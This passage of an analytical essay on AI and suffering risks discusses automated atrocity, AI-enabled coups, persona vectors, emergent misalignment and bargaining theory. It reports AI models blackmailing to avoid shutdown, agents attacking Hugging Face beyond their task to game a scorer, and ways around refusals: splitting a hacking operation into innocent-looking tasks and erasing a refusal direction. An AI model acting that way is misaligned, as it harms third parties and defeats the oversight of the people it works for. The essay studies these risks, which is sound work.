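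Machines might make an even larger difference to prolonged suffering than to killing. A gunman needs only a few seconds per victim, but a prison needs guards day and night for as long as it exists. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989, or one for every 180 inhabitants, and could still watch most people only some of the time. Prolonged terror is hard to sustain because the people who carry it out get tired and must be paid, and machines could make it much easier. Since s-risk researchers worry about prolonged suffering at least as much as about death, evidence from massacres probably understates what automation would change.

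A machine would also be less likely to defect. The outside world learned a great deal about Syria's prisons from a military photographer, known as Caesar, who smuggled out tens of thousands of pictures of dead prisoners in 2013. The Syrian government employed him to document the bodies, and an automatic camera could have done his job. However, machines keep logs, which may give investigators more evidence than a conversation between two officers would, but only if someone outside can get them.

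*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, applies the argument to seizing power. People who want to take over a state have needed soldiers to fight and officials to keep the government running, and any of them could refuse. The paper warns that leaders could replace these soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to the leaders alone, that someone could build secret loyalties into systems that an army later relies on, or that a small group could have sole access to the most capable AI. This argument has better historical support than the one about massacres, because refusal has stopped coups. It also bears on massacres indirectly, since a ruler who no longer needs anyone's cooperation has less reason to fear a backlash.

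*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that the worst futures may come from a fanatic controlling intent-aligned AI, meaning AI that tries to do what its controller wants. The AI would not need any goal of its own to hurt people.

### Experiments on delegating dishonesty

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) found that people were much more willing to cheat when they could delegate to a machine without spelling out what they wanted. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned more money for reporting higher numbers, up to 6 cents a roll. When they reported the rolls themselves, 95 percent were honest. When they had to write explicit rules for a machine to follow, about 75 percent requested honest reports. That fell to about half when they chose example data to train the machine, and to about 15 percent when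 they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

The researchers next had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language, and gave these to human agents and to AI language models. The humans earned a bonus for doing what the instructions asked. A second task was about tax. Participants had to declare income they had earned, and 35 percent of whatever they declared went to the Red Cross. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary of the research, gives these rates of compliance with requests to cheat as much as possible:

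| Task | Human agents | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Die rolls | 42% | 93% |
| Tax | 26% | 61% |

Three other models gave similar results. In the die-roll task, a general reminder about fairness and integrity made GPT-4 mostly refuse to cheat, but the other three models still mostly complied. In the tax task, the same reminder at the end of the user's instructions made every model except Llama mostly honest. The most effective fix in both tasks was a flat ban on misreporting at the end of the user's own instructions, which a dishonest user would be unlikely to add. However, people did not ask machines to cheat more than they asked humans to in the die-roll task, and the difference in the tax task was small.

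The study is good evidence that vague goals make people comfortable requesting things they would not do themselves, but weak evidence about violence. The stakes were a few cents, developers train models much harder to refuse serious harm than petty cheating, and all four models were old by late 2026. The human figures don't transfer to violence either. Fewer than half of the human agents would cheat at dice for a stranger, while at least 80 percent of Battalion 101 shot people alongside their comrades. The two situations differ in almost every respect, but 42 percent is clearly not an upper limit on human compliance with something worse. Perfectly obedient machines would have raised compliance in a unit like Trapp's by only 10 or 20 percentage points.

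### Whether AI systems would refuse

Developers can train an AI system to refuse, and some already try to. In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a constitution describing how it wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic writes that illegitimate seizures of power have needed the cooperation of many people, and asks Claude to think of itself as one of those "many hands" and refuse to help. But the constitution covers the company's general models, and Anthropic allows for specialised ones that don't fully fit it.

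Evidence on what models do is mixed. *AgentHarm* (2025), by Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues, gave AI agents malicious multi-step tasks, such as fraud and harassment, and found several leading models surprisingly compliant. Andrew Hundt and colleagues (2025) asked language models whether a robot should follow harmful commands. Every model approved at least one command that could seriously hurt someone, such as taking away a user's mobility aid. The models in both studies are out of date, and later ones may refuse more reliably.

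Dividing up the work can get an AI to do what it would otherwise refuse, much as it did with the policemen. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. They got Claude to do most of the work by breaking the operation into small tasks that looked innocent and telling it that it was working for a security firm.

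A model's refusals are also easier to remove than a soldier's. Andy Arditi and colleagues (2024) examined 13 openly available chat models and found that refusal depended on a single pattern in each model's internal activity. When they erased the pattern, the models largely stopped refusing. A government that controls its own models could train them to obey from the start.

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes designing AI agents to refuse illegal orders, especially when they work for a government. Dictators often give illegal orders without bothering to change the law, though they could change it to get around such refusals. Hitler authorised the murder of disabled patients in a secret letter and never made it legal. A German judge, Lothar Kreyssig, objected that the killings were illegal, but he was almost alone among his colleagues and had to retire. A law-following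 system would have raised the same objection in every office that used it. Hitler would then have had to pass a law in public or replace the system, and either would have warned opponents.

This uniformity is the best reason for optimism about AI refusal. If each of 500 policemen has a 10 percent chance of refusing, about 50 will refuse and the massacre will almost certainly go ahead. Now suppose the organiser uses 500 copies of one AI model, and there is a 10 percent chance that its training has made it reliably refuse such orders. There is then a 90 percent chance that every copy obeys, and a 10 percent chance that they all refuse and nobody dies. The average refusal rate is the same, but the AI copies are more likely to stop the killing.

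The advantage disappears if the organiser can keep trying. If the model had an independent 10 percent chance of complying with each new wording of an order, the chance of at least one success in thirty attempts would be 96 percent. A fresh copy of the model would have no record of the earlier attempts, so it wouldn't warn anyone about them. The risk of a future atrocity that relies on AI therefore depends heavily on whether the person giving the orders can also retrain or replace the system, and whether anyone else sees the orders it refuses.

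## Separating human motives for cruelty from those of artificial agents

An AI system that obeys a cruel ruler serves a human motive, but a system with aims of its own might have none of the motives that historians find in perpetrators. Assuming that it shares those motives is anthropomorphism, which means attributing human motives or feelings to a non-human agent without adequate evidence. Before using a past atrocity to predict what such a system would do, a forecaster should ask what produced the motive behind the atrocity and whether anything similar shapes the system.

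### Where human cruelty comes from

Six motives cover most of the historical cases:

- Sadists enjoy other people's pain, as some members of Aum Shinrikyo apparently did.
- People who want revenge hurt someone they think has wronged them, as Hitler did when he had the plotters of July 1944 hanged.
- Ideology can make cruelty seem like a duty, as it did to the men who ran the Reich Security Main Office.
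- Frightened people hurt others to protect themselves, which is how many Rwandan killers explained what they had done.
- People who want some gain use cruelty to get it, as Leopold's agents did to get rubber.
- Indifferent people ignore the suffering they cause, as most of us do with factory farming.

Nobody knows for certain why some people enjoy cruelty. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) suggests that sadism and psychopathy gave some of our ancestors an advantage in certain conditions. No known part of AI training makes pain pleasant to watch, though training that rewarded hurting rivals might have a similar effect.

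Revenge has a clearer origin. Someone who reliably hits back is a riskier target, so natural selection probably favoured people who felt the urge to do so. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton) cites a review which found that people don't seem to think about deterrence when they take revenge, and may take it even where it deters nobody. AI systems that play repeated games against each other could likewise learn to punish because punishment deters others.

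Ideology relies on loyalty to a group, and one hypothesis is that hostility towards outsiders came from competition between groups of early humans. A language model can write propaganda for any cause, but it has no group whose approval it needs. Developers could create something closer to group hostility by training AI systems in teams and keeping only the teams that beat the others.

Fear kept our ancestors alive, but a machine could resist being switched off without feeling fear, because it can't finish its task once it is off. However, it is hard to see what in software would correspond to the Rwandan killers' fear of their own neighbours.

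Of the human motives for cruelty, gain and indifference apply most easily to AI systems. Gain applies because almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, energy and computers. Indifference needs no special cause, only a lack of concern for others. Evolution gave most people some concern, whereas an AI system has only as much as its training has given it.

### Causing suffering without malice

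Mutilating workers was an instrumental goal for Leopold, a means to profit, whereas a sadist wants the victim's pain for its own sake, as a terminal goal.

An artificial agent could have a terminal goal that no human has ever had, such as proving as many theorems as possible. Suppose it finds that it can do this faster by running billions of simulated minds, and that minds which suffer need slightly less computing power than minds which don't. If that is its only goal, it will run the minds that suffer.

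A simple formula separates this agent from a cruel one. Let $g$ be what the agent gains from a harmful act compared with its best harmless alternative, $h$ the harm to the victims, and $w$ the weight the agent gives to their welfare. It commits the act if

$$g > w h$$

| Weight on the victims' welfare | When the agent would do 100 units of harm |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (caring) | Only if it gains more than 50 |
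| 0 (indifferent) | If it gains anything at all |
| −0.1 (spiteful) | Even if it loses almost 10 |

An indifferent agent will give up the harm as soon as someone offers it a harmless method that works slightly better, while a spiteful agent will pay to keep hurting people. (An agent may also threaten or hurt others to win concessions, without valuing the harm itself.)

Among artificial agents, spite is probably much rarer than indifference, but it could still account for more of the expected suffering. Suppose, for illustration, a 50 percent chance of a powerful indifferent agent that devotes 0.1 percent of its resources to something that causes suffering, and a 1 percent chance of a spiteful one that devotes 10 percent. The expected share of resources causing suffering is then 0.05 percent from indifference and 0.1 percent from spite. So a forecaster can't ignore human motives just because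 most artificial agents would lack them.

Human motives for cruelty could still reach an AI system through the people who control it, training that rewards hostility, or the human text it learns from.

### People who control an obedient system

The history of cruelty applies most directly to the people who control AI, because they are human. Althaus and Baumann argue that dictators with highly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits were involved in some of the greatest catastrophes in history. Their main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. They ask readers to imagine Hitler or Stalin with an AI that did what he wanted and the ability to escape death by uploading his mind to a computer. Nobody would be left to restrain his sadism. Uploading would also put human motives directly into a machine, without training.

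Some of the evidence about the three men's characters is doubtful. The claim that Mao enjoyed watching torture comes from a biography by Jung Chang and Jon Halliday that many historians have criticised for its use of sources. The claim that Hitler loved the film of the plotters' deaths comes from Albert Speer, his armaments minister, who spent his later life distancing himself from Hitler.

The larger problem is selection bias. Althaus and Baumann concede in a footnote that they, like journalists and historians, may see more signs of malevolence in leaders who did great harm and overlook them in leaders who did good. To show that personality matters, they list autocrats who seemed more benevolent and enacted fairly good policies, including Lee Kuan Yew, Marcus Aurelius and Mustafa Kemal Atatürk. This list has the same weakness in reverse. Turkish forces killed thousands of people in the Kurdish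 region of Dersim in 1937–38, while Atatürk was president, and a writer who started from that event might have described his personality differently.

Althaus and Baumann have a better comparison within a single system. Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology but caused much less harm, which suggests that the leader's character made a difference. However, Khrushchev had helped carry out Stalin's purges in Moscow and Ukraine in the 1930s. It seems unlikely that his character had changed completely by the 1950s, so his situation must have mattered too. Althaus and Baumann themselves think fanatical ideologies have plausibly had a much bigger effect on history than individual personalities.

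A proper test would rate the personalities of all autocrats, using only evidence from before they took power, and then compare those ratings with how many people each of them killed. Nobody has done this, and it would be very hard. Even then, the results might not apply to whoever controls a powerful AI, because revolutions favour people who are willing to murder their friends, while elections and company boards select for other traits. But elections and boards don't reliably keep out malevolent people, because the most dangerous ones are often good at hiding their malevolence. Churchill and Truman, for example, both believed for a time that they could trust Stalin.

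### Training that rewards hurting rivals

Macé and colleagues, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, define spite as a terminal preference for frustrating what others want, at least under some conditions. They describe four ways training could produce it.

Competition is the simplest way that training could reward an artificial agent for harming another. Suppose developers keep whichever of two agents scores higher. The agents would normally score 50 and 52, but the weaker one can sabotage its rival, which lowers its own score by 1 point and the rival's by 5. It then wins by 49 to 47, although both scores are lower. If the developers instead judged each agent only by its own score, sabotage would reduce the weaker agent's score from 50 to 49, and training would discourage it.

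Spite can benefit an agent because rivals are more likely to give in when they expect the agent to accept losses in order to hurt them. An AI could also pick up spite by imitating people who retaliate even when it does them no good.

The last route is a failure to generalise, in which a useful habit becomes harmful outside the conditions where the agent learned it. Macé and colleagues give the example of agents that threaten to punish a single betrayal forever. If the threat works, nobody betrays anyone during training, so the punishment never happens and training never makes it less harsh. After deployment, one betrayal could set off endless retaliation.

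These arguments are theoretical, and nobody has shown that an AI system has acquired spite as a terminal preference in any of these ways. The argument from competition also requires agents that can affect each other's scores. One common way of training language models compares each attempt at a task with the average of several others, but the attempts normally run separately, so the model can't gain by sabotaging other attempts.

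Macé and colleagues aren't confident that developers could reduce spite in a system whose goals had otherwise gone wrong, because nobody knows how reliably early training shapes an agent's final goals. Developers also can't just train AI systems never to punish anyone, since some punishment discourages bad behaviour, and it is hard to tell from outside whether an agent punishes for that reason or for its own sake. Still, judging agents by their own scores takes little effort, and it seems worth doing even if the risk is small.

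### Human text and evil characters

Language models learn by predicting enormous amounts of human writing, which includes war propaganda, crime novels and the speeches of dictators. They can therefore imitate malice even if nobody has rewarded them for it. In a 2025 test, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail to stay online. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reports that the company now mainly blames internet text that "portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". If Anthropic is right, the blackmail came more from human stories about machines than from a humanlike fear of death.

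In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues published a way to locate such characters inside a model. While a language model writes, its internal state at each word is a long list of numbers. The researchers have the model answer questions as an evil character and then as a harmless one, average the numbers for each, and subtract:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{evil}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}$$

Adding an "evil" persona vector to a model's state makes its answers more evil. According to ZME Science's *Anthropic says it's vaccinating its AI with evil data*, a chatbot with the vector added suggested unethical acts, expressed contempt and admired dictators.

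*Steering at the Source* (2026) prints a definition of "evil" from this line of work that includes causing suffering "out of malice and hatred" and deriving satisfaction from human pain. Because the researchers wrote the hatred into their instructions, its appearance is not evidence that the model had been hiding it. The vector shows that the model can represent such a character, as a novelist can, but does not show whether the model has the character's aims when nobody asks for it.

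In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) looked for these vectors at 17 points in the training of OLMo-3, a small open model. They could extract working vectors after only 0.22 percent of its initial training on text. Vectors from early in that training still worked on the finished assistant, so later safety training had made the evil character less likely to appear but hadn't erased it. The effect was moderate, with the vector raising the average evil score in one set of tests by 7 to 22 points out of 100, from a starting point of 1 or 2.

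Moskvoretskii and colleagues also sorted the evil answers by psychologist Roy Baumeister's four roots of evil: harm as a means to an end, attacks driven by wounded pride, harm in the name of a moral ideal, and sadism. Wounded pride and idealism were rare, while sadism became more common early in training. Historically, by contrast, people who believed they were doing right led several of the worst atrocities. Their prompts explain part of the result, but it suggests that a model playing an evil character writes more like a film villain than a fanatic, so a safety team that monitors only for "evil" could miss fanaticism.

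### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that language models trained to write computer code with security holes also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases like this, where narrow training makes a model harmful in general. A popular explanation is that the training strengthens malicious characters the model had already learned from human text, since a person who would sabotage code would probably do other bad things too.

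Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, tested how consistent this supposed character is. They trained six copies of the model Qwen 2.5 32B on different kinds of bad material. They asked each copy 350 questions ten times and had another model rate how harmful the answers were. They also showed each copy descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which one it resembled.

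| Training material | Questions with at least one harmful answer in ten tries | How often the model chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, extreme sports and bad medical advice (three models) | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% |

If a single malicious character were behind the models' behaviour, they should have described themselves similarly in every row, but three of them behaved badly and described themselves as good. When asked to pick out its own answers, the model trained on insecure code recognised 97 percent of its harmless ones but only 14 percent of its most harmful ones. In a human, we might call this denial or hypocrisy. Weckauff and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that the training changed what the models did without much changing how they described themselves.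 Early analysis of the models' internal activity supports this explanation. The models that called themselves misaligned may also have been playing a part, so their statements aren't reliable evidence of a motive either.

Other work from 2026 makes the effect look weaker and less uniform. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports misaligned answers in 1.75 to 5.25 percent of cases after training on insecure code, with margins of error that reach or come close to zero, compared with none in the original model. Betley and colleagues had found that "educational" training data, in which the user gives a harmless reason for wanting insecure code, didn't make models misaligned, which suggested that the apparent intention behind the code mattered. In the newer runs, however, the educational data led to misaligned answers in 4.5 to 7.25 percent of cases. The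 newer results have margins of error too wide to refute the original finding, but they are a good reason not to rely on it.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that some questions drew more harmful answers than others. They could predict how harmful a model's answer would be after the bad training by measuring its internal activity as it read the question before that training. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, until the researchers noticed that the good and bad training examples differed in length. After evening out the lengths, they could still make the models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly, whereas human character rarely changes that easily.

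### Cruel text and cruel aims

An agent with a stable aim to cause suffering would pursue it in many settings, choose harm over an equally rewarding harmless option, and give up something it wanted in order to do more harm. None of these experiments tests for such an aim, and some of the results are evidence against it. In every model that Weckauff and colleagues tested, more questions got at least one harmful answer in ten tries than in a single try, so the models often answered the same question harmfully on one try and harmlessly on another.

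If a model gave a harmful answer 5 percent of the time, independently of its earlier answers, it would complete a plan that needs ten harmful steps in a row about once in 10 trillion attempts. The real chance is much higher, because a model that has started to play a character tends to continue. But continuing to play a character is still very different from what Himmler did. He pursued the same purpose for years and reorganised whole institutions to achieve it.

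The difference matters less if the model can act. A model that plays a villain for only an hour can still damage whatever it controls during that time. If it keeps notes, the next copy may read them and keep playing the role.

### What the agents that attacked Hugging Face wanted

A case from July 2026 shows how hard it is to infer a motive from behaviour. During a cybersecurity test, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI later let outside investigators read about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

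Someone who saw only the agents' behaviour could easily have taken them for fanatics. Hundreds joined within hours, and some gave up their own chance of success to help what they called the collective. One wrote, "We should obey collective," a sentence that would make a historian suspect a cult if it appeared in a soldier's diary.

Their reasoning points to something duller. The test had unintentionally given many agents tasks that were impossible, and these were usually the ones that began looking for ways to cheat. They wanted a passing score, and hoped to learn at Hugging Face how the test's automated scorer worked. METR classified the reasons of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, and an agent could have several:

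| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 percent of the agents were motivated mainly by the scorer, and about 30 percent by solutions or records. No category of motive involved hostility towards Hugging Face or people. The agents thought the scorer would check how they had got their answers, but as far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never set up such a check.

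The counts are rough because AI systems did the classifying and the investigators had no time to check it in detail. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out some of what drives its behaviour. In one respect, though, this reasoning is better evidence than the interrogations Browning relied on, because the agents wrote it as they acted and showed little concern that anyone would read it. The link with impossible tasks also supports the conclusion, since agents that hated their target would have had the same reason to attack it whatever their task.

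The motive also affects what would prevent another attack. If the agents had mainly wanted the answers, storing the answers somewhere safer might be enough. If they mainly wanted to satisfy a scorer, developers need to remove impossible tasks and make sure the scorer doesn't reward cheating.

### Looking for hatred and feeling safe without it

People who attribute human hatred to a machine will look for the wrong warning signs. They may watch for anger, hostility toward particular enemies or pleasure in winning, and miss a system that does damage while working on something else. They may also choose the wrong remedy, such as trying to appease an agent that has no grievance and is optimizing for a passing score.

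It is a mistake to conclude that a machine without hatred is safe. In the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, says that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, yet they attacked a real company. Many recognised that this was outside their task, and at least one refused to take part because it considered the attack malicious. But ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did, and METR found none that tried to alert a human. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, another investigator calls the incident "a major warning shot".

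One agent gave "task impossible, peers doing it" as its reasons for continuing. This sounds like the conformity of the policemen at Józefów, but they had to live with their comrades afterwards. The agent may have written this only because it had learned from people who reason that way, so the resemblance doesn't show that it felt pressure to conform.

The attack breached a company's security but caused far less suffering than an atrocity, so it is evidence about motives, not about how much suffering AI could cause. The history of slavery, where most of the suffering was incidental, is more relevant to that question. Most slaveholders presumably had some capacity for pity, but a machine might have none.

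### Questions to ask before transferring a motive

1. Whose motive is it? If a person will control the system, evidence about human cruelty applies to that person, after allowing for how people like that gain control.
2. What produced the motive in humans, and does anything similar happen in the system's training? An answer should name a particular pressure, such as a contest in which only the top scorer survives.
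3. Was the cruelty an end or a means? If it was a means, check whether the machine would have an easier way to get the same thing.
4. Does the evidence consist of what the system writes or of what it does? Cruel answers to a questionnaire are weak evidence, especially if the researchers asked for a cruel character.
5. Would the system still cause harm if a harmless option worked equally well? If so, it may value the harm itself.
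6. How much of the predicted harm would remain if the system felt nothing towards its victims? If most of it would, the forecast doesn't depend on the human motive, and the forecaster can leave it out.

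## Testing the assumption that future agents will be rational or benevolent

Forecasters can adjust the historical rate of atrocities for better norms, stronger institutions or different motives. Some optimists would instead discard the rate, because they expect whoever runs the far future to be too rational or too kind to do what Hitler or Leopold did. If they are right, we can learn very little about the far future from past atrocities.

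### The case for optimism

Cruelty is usually wasteful. Nazi Germany drove out Jewish scientists who went on to help its enemies, and its nuclear programme failed partly because the regime rejected relativity and quantum mechanics as "Jewish physics". *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* attributes such losses to fanatics' refusal to accept evidence, and notes that liberal democracies control roughly 75 percent of the world's GDP. If cruel societies keep falling behind, they should become rarer the longer societies compete.

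People may also become more generous as they become richer. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse set out this argument in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), although they doubt that it goes far enough. A second house matters less to its owner than the first did, but the second life she saves may matter as much as the first. Suppose someone with wealth $W$ spends $s$ on herself and gives away the rest, and that her satisfaction is

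$$\ln s + w\,(W - s)$$

where $w$ measures how much she cares about doing good. Her best choice is to spend $1/w$ on herself, or everything if she has less than that. If $w$ is 0.001, she keeps the first 1,000 units and gives away everything beyond them. With 500 units she gives nothing. With a million she gives away 99.9 percent, although her values haven't changed.

Better thinking could improve future agents' values. Many moral disputes come from disagreements about facts or errors in reasoning, which AI advisers far more capable than any human could clear up. If people who reflect carefully tend to reach the same conclusions, cruelty that depends on confusion should disappear.

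In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill also argued that people often do good things because they are good, but hardly anyone does bad things because they are bad. Thousands of charities try to reduce malaria, hunger or cruelty to animals, and none try to increase them. Most torturers want a confession, a profit or revenge. If people could get what they want harmlessly, much of the harm should stop, while the deliberate good would continue.

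Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, relied on similar reasoning. They expected future people's concern for others to outweigh any wish to hurt them. They also thought that our descendants, who will know more than we do, could decide for themselves whether to settle space.

### Rational agents with bad aims

The argument from waste applies only to agents that value what cruelty wastes. In his 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis. A superb planner could devote itself to curing disease, counting grains of sand or punishing heretics. The thesis is about which agents are possible, not how common each kind will be.

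Moral realists, who believe that moral facts don't depend on what anyone wants, reply that if torture is wrong as a matter of fact, a sufficiently intelligent agent should be able to discover this, much as it would discover a theorem. Some aims also seem irrational in themselves. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays, and would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on a Wednesday. He makes no mistake about the facts or about how to get what he wants, yet most people would call him irrational. Perhaps an agent that ignores other people's pain is irrational in a similar way.

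Bostrom answers that he uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and choosing means to an end. A system could be brilliant at these and have no moral insight. This answer seems sufficient for forecasting, because developers, armies and markets reward skill at getting results.

MacAskill and Moorhouse point out in their Forethought essay that moral knowledge might not help even if everyone could have it. If believing that something is wrong always makes people reluctant to do it, they may avoid learning that it is wrong, as many of us avoid hearing how much we should give to charity. If moral beliefs don't necessarily motivate anyone, a ruler could know that torture is wrong and torture people anyway.

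Cruel agents' wastefulness also protects their victims only while those agents have rivals or are short of resources. The Soviet Union remained a superpower for decades despite its inefficient economy, partly because its leaders exempted weapons research from much of their ideology. A regime that had defeated every competitor could be far more wasteful and still survive.

The argument from wealth has a similar gap, because the formula doesn't require the cause to be good. If $w$ measured how much someone wanted to see heretics suffer, the same person would spend 99.9 percent of a million units on punishing them. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that some selfish wishes may never run out either, such as wanting more and more shrines to oneself. They estimate in the Forethought essay that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of what their wealth could earn at a 5 percent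 return. This is weak evidence, since people millions of times richer might behave differently, but it doesn't suggest that wealth alone makes people give most of it away.

### Why rational parties still fight

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon argued that because war destroys lives and property, there should nearly always be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. Suppose North and South dispute a region worth 100 units, and each would lose 10 units' worth of lives and property in a war. If North has a 70 percent chance of winning, it can expect 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 units from a war, and South can expect 20. Any split that gives North between 60 and 80 units is better for both than war. Fearon gave three reasons why rational leaders might fight anyway.

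Leaders may have private information about their own strength, and a motive to exaggerate it. Suppose North thinks there is a 20 percent chance that South is stronger than it looks and would win 60 percent of the time. A weak South would give up as much as 80 units, but a strong one would give up only 50. North can demand 50 and be sure of peace, or demand 80 and fight if South turns out to be strong. Against a strong South, a war is worth 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to North, so demanding 80 brings it

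$$0.8 \times 80 + 0.2 \times 30 = 70$$

units on average. North therefore demands 80 and accepts a one-in-five risk of war. A strong South can't prevent this by announcing its strength, because a weak South would say the same thing.

Commitment problems can cause a war even if both sides know everything. Suppose the region yields 10 units a year for ten years, whoever wins a war keeps it, and after the first year South will have new weapons that cut North's chance of winning to 20 percent. North and South could agree today on a 70–30 split, which both prefer to war. But once South has its weapons, it can demand a new deal over the remaining 90 units. North could then expect only 0.2 × 90 − 10 = 8 units from fighting and could get at most 28 by bargaining. Even with all 10 units from the first year, its total would be at most 38.

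| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 60 | 20 |
| A 70–30 deal that both sides keep | 70 | 30 |
| Peace now and a new deal after South rearms | 38 at most | 62 at least |

North attacks, although both sides would do better under the deal. South would promise never to reopen it, but nobody could enforce that promise. Fearon thought something similar may have contributed to the Winter War of 1939. Finland refused to give Stalin some tiny islands, partly because it feared he would use them to press for more.

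The third reason is that the prize may be indivisible. Fearon found this the least convincing of the three, since one side can usually pay the other or concede something elsewhere. But payment doesn't help if people consider the prize sacred. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives the example of the hill in Jerusalem that is Judaism's holiest site and also holds Islam's third holiest. It argues that fanatics treat more things as sacred, and that other people believe fanatics' threats but not their promises, which makes commitment problems worse too.

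More capable agents could remove some of these causes. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligent systems to make iron-clad contracts possible. South could then bind itself with such a contract, and North would have no reason to attack. But such contracts would have to exist before the dispute reached a crisis, and both sides would have to trust whoever built the system that enforced them.

### Threats of suffering

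A government or AI system that can make unbreakable promises can also make unbreakable threats. In an example from the Forethought essay, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice threatens to mistreat a great many of them unless Bob hands over some of his resources. Their suffering interests her only because Bob will give up resources to prevent it, and the more compassionate he is, the more she can extract.

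Suppose Alice demands 20 units, and carrying out the threat would cost her 1. If $p$ is the chance that Bob gives in, she gains on average

$$20p - (1-p)$$

which is positive whenever $p$ is more than about 5 percent. A rational Alice could therefore make a threat that she expects to have to carry out 19 times in 20. Once Bob has refused, she would save a unit by letting the animals go, so she needs some way to bind herself in advance, such as a machine that acts automatically. She might also want to show her next victim that she means what she says.

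Bob's best defence is to make it known that he never gives in. Some governments refuse to pay ransoms for this reason, but kidnappers have still murdered their citizens. If Alice and Bob both commit before learning what the other has done, the animals suffer and nobody gains. Nuclear deterrence already depends on threats of mass death from governments that would rather not carry them out.

Nobody has a good estimate of how often future agents would carry out such threats. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that they haven't studied the question in depth, and that researchers publish little about it because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them. Still, the argument depends only on differing values, a way to commit to threats, and some chance of misjudgement. Anyone who predicts that future agents will be too rational to be cruel has to explain why at least one of these will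 be missing.

### A survey on eternal punishment

MacAskill's asymmetry depends on hardly anyone wanting suffering for its own sake. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a relevant survey of 3,082 adults in six countries. The researchers kept 1,084 responses, an average of about 180 per country. They excluded people who failed attention checks, did not say they had answered honestly, gave an impossible age, or gave percentages of humanity deserving great happiness and endless pain that added up to far more than 100.

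Respondents rated three statements on a seven-point scale. One was that if hell did not exist, "we should create it to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever". Another was that the world should have a system that makes deserving people "feel unbearable pain forever". The third was that the respondent would create such a system if they could. The researchers counted an answer as "consistent and concerning" only if the person rated a statement 5 or higher, chose "Forever" when asked how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and thought at least 1 percent of humanity deserved this.

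| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| We should create hell | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have such a system | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system | 7–11% | 16–23% |

Random clicking can't explain these totals. Someone answering at random would have a 3 in 7 chance of agreeing with a statement and a 1 in 11 chance of choosing "Forever", the last option, so only about 4 percent of random respondents would qualify. But a respondent who always picked the most extreme answer about punishment could easily qualify. The results stayed similar, though slightly less punitive, when the researchers applied stricter filters that left 748 people.

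The differences between countries are much less reliable. The American and British respondents came from one online recruitment service and the rest from another, and neither sample was representative. In Pakistan, only 13 percent of respondents passed the filters. If each country had supplied a sixth of the original sample, that would leave about 67 Pakistanis, and the country's 11 percent would represent seven people. Even with 180 respondents, the margin of error would be about 5 or 6 percentage points.

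People also give up nothing when they endorse a punishment in a survey. Althaus and his co-authors suspect that many respondents read the questions quickly and meant only that they disliked evil people. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky opens his book *Behave* with a detailed fantasy of torturing Hitler, but insists that he would never want to act on it. The researchers reply that with a sufficiently powerful AI system, carrying out a wish might take no more effort than answering a question. That would make careless wishes more dangerous, but it doesn't show that the answers reflect settled values. A better survey would ask people to give up some of their payment to support the punishment, present them with arguments against it, and question them again a month later.

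Despite these problems, the survey is some evidence that a minority too large to ignore finds eternal torture acceptable in principle. It also shows a gap in the argument from motives. People who want hell presumably want it because they think it is just, so even if MacAskill is right that almost nobody pursues evil as such, people could still torture others while believing they are doing good.

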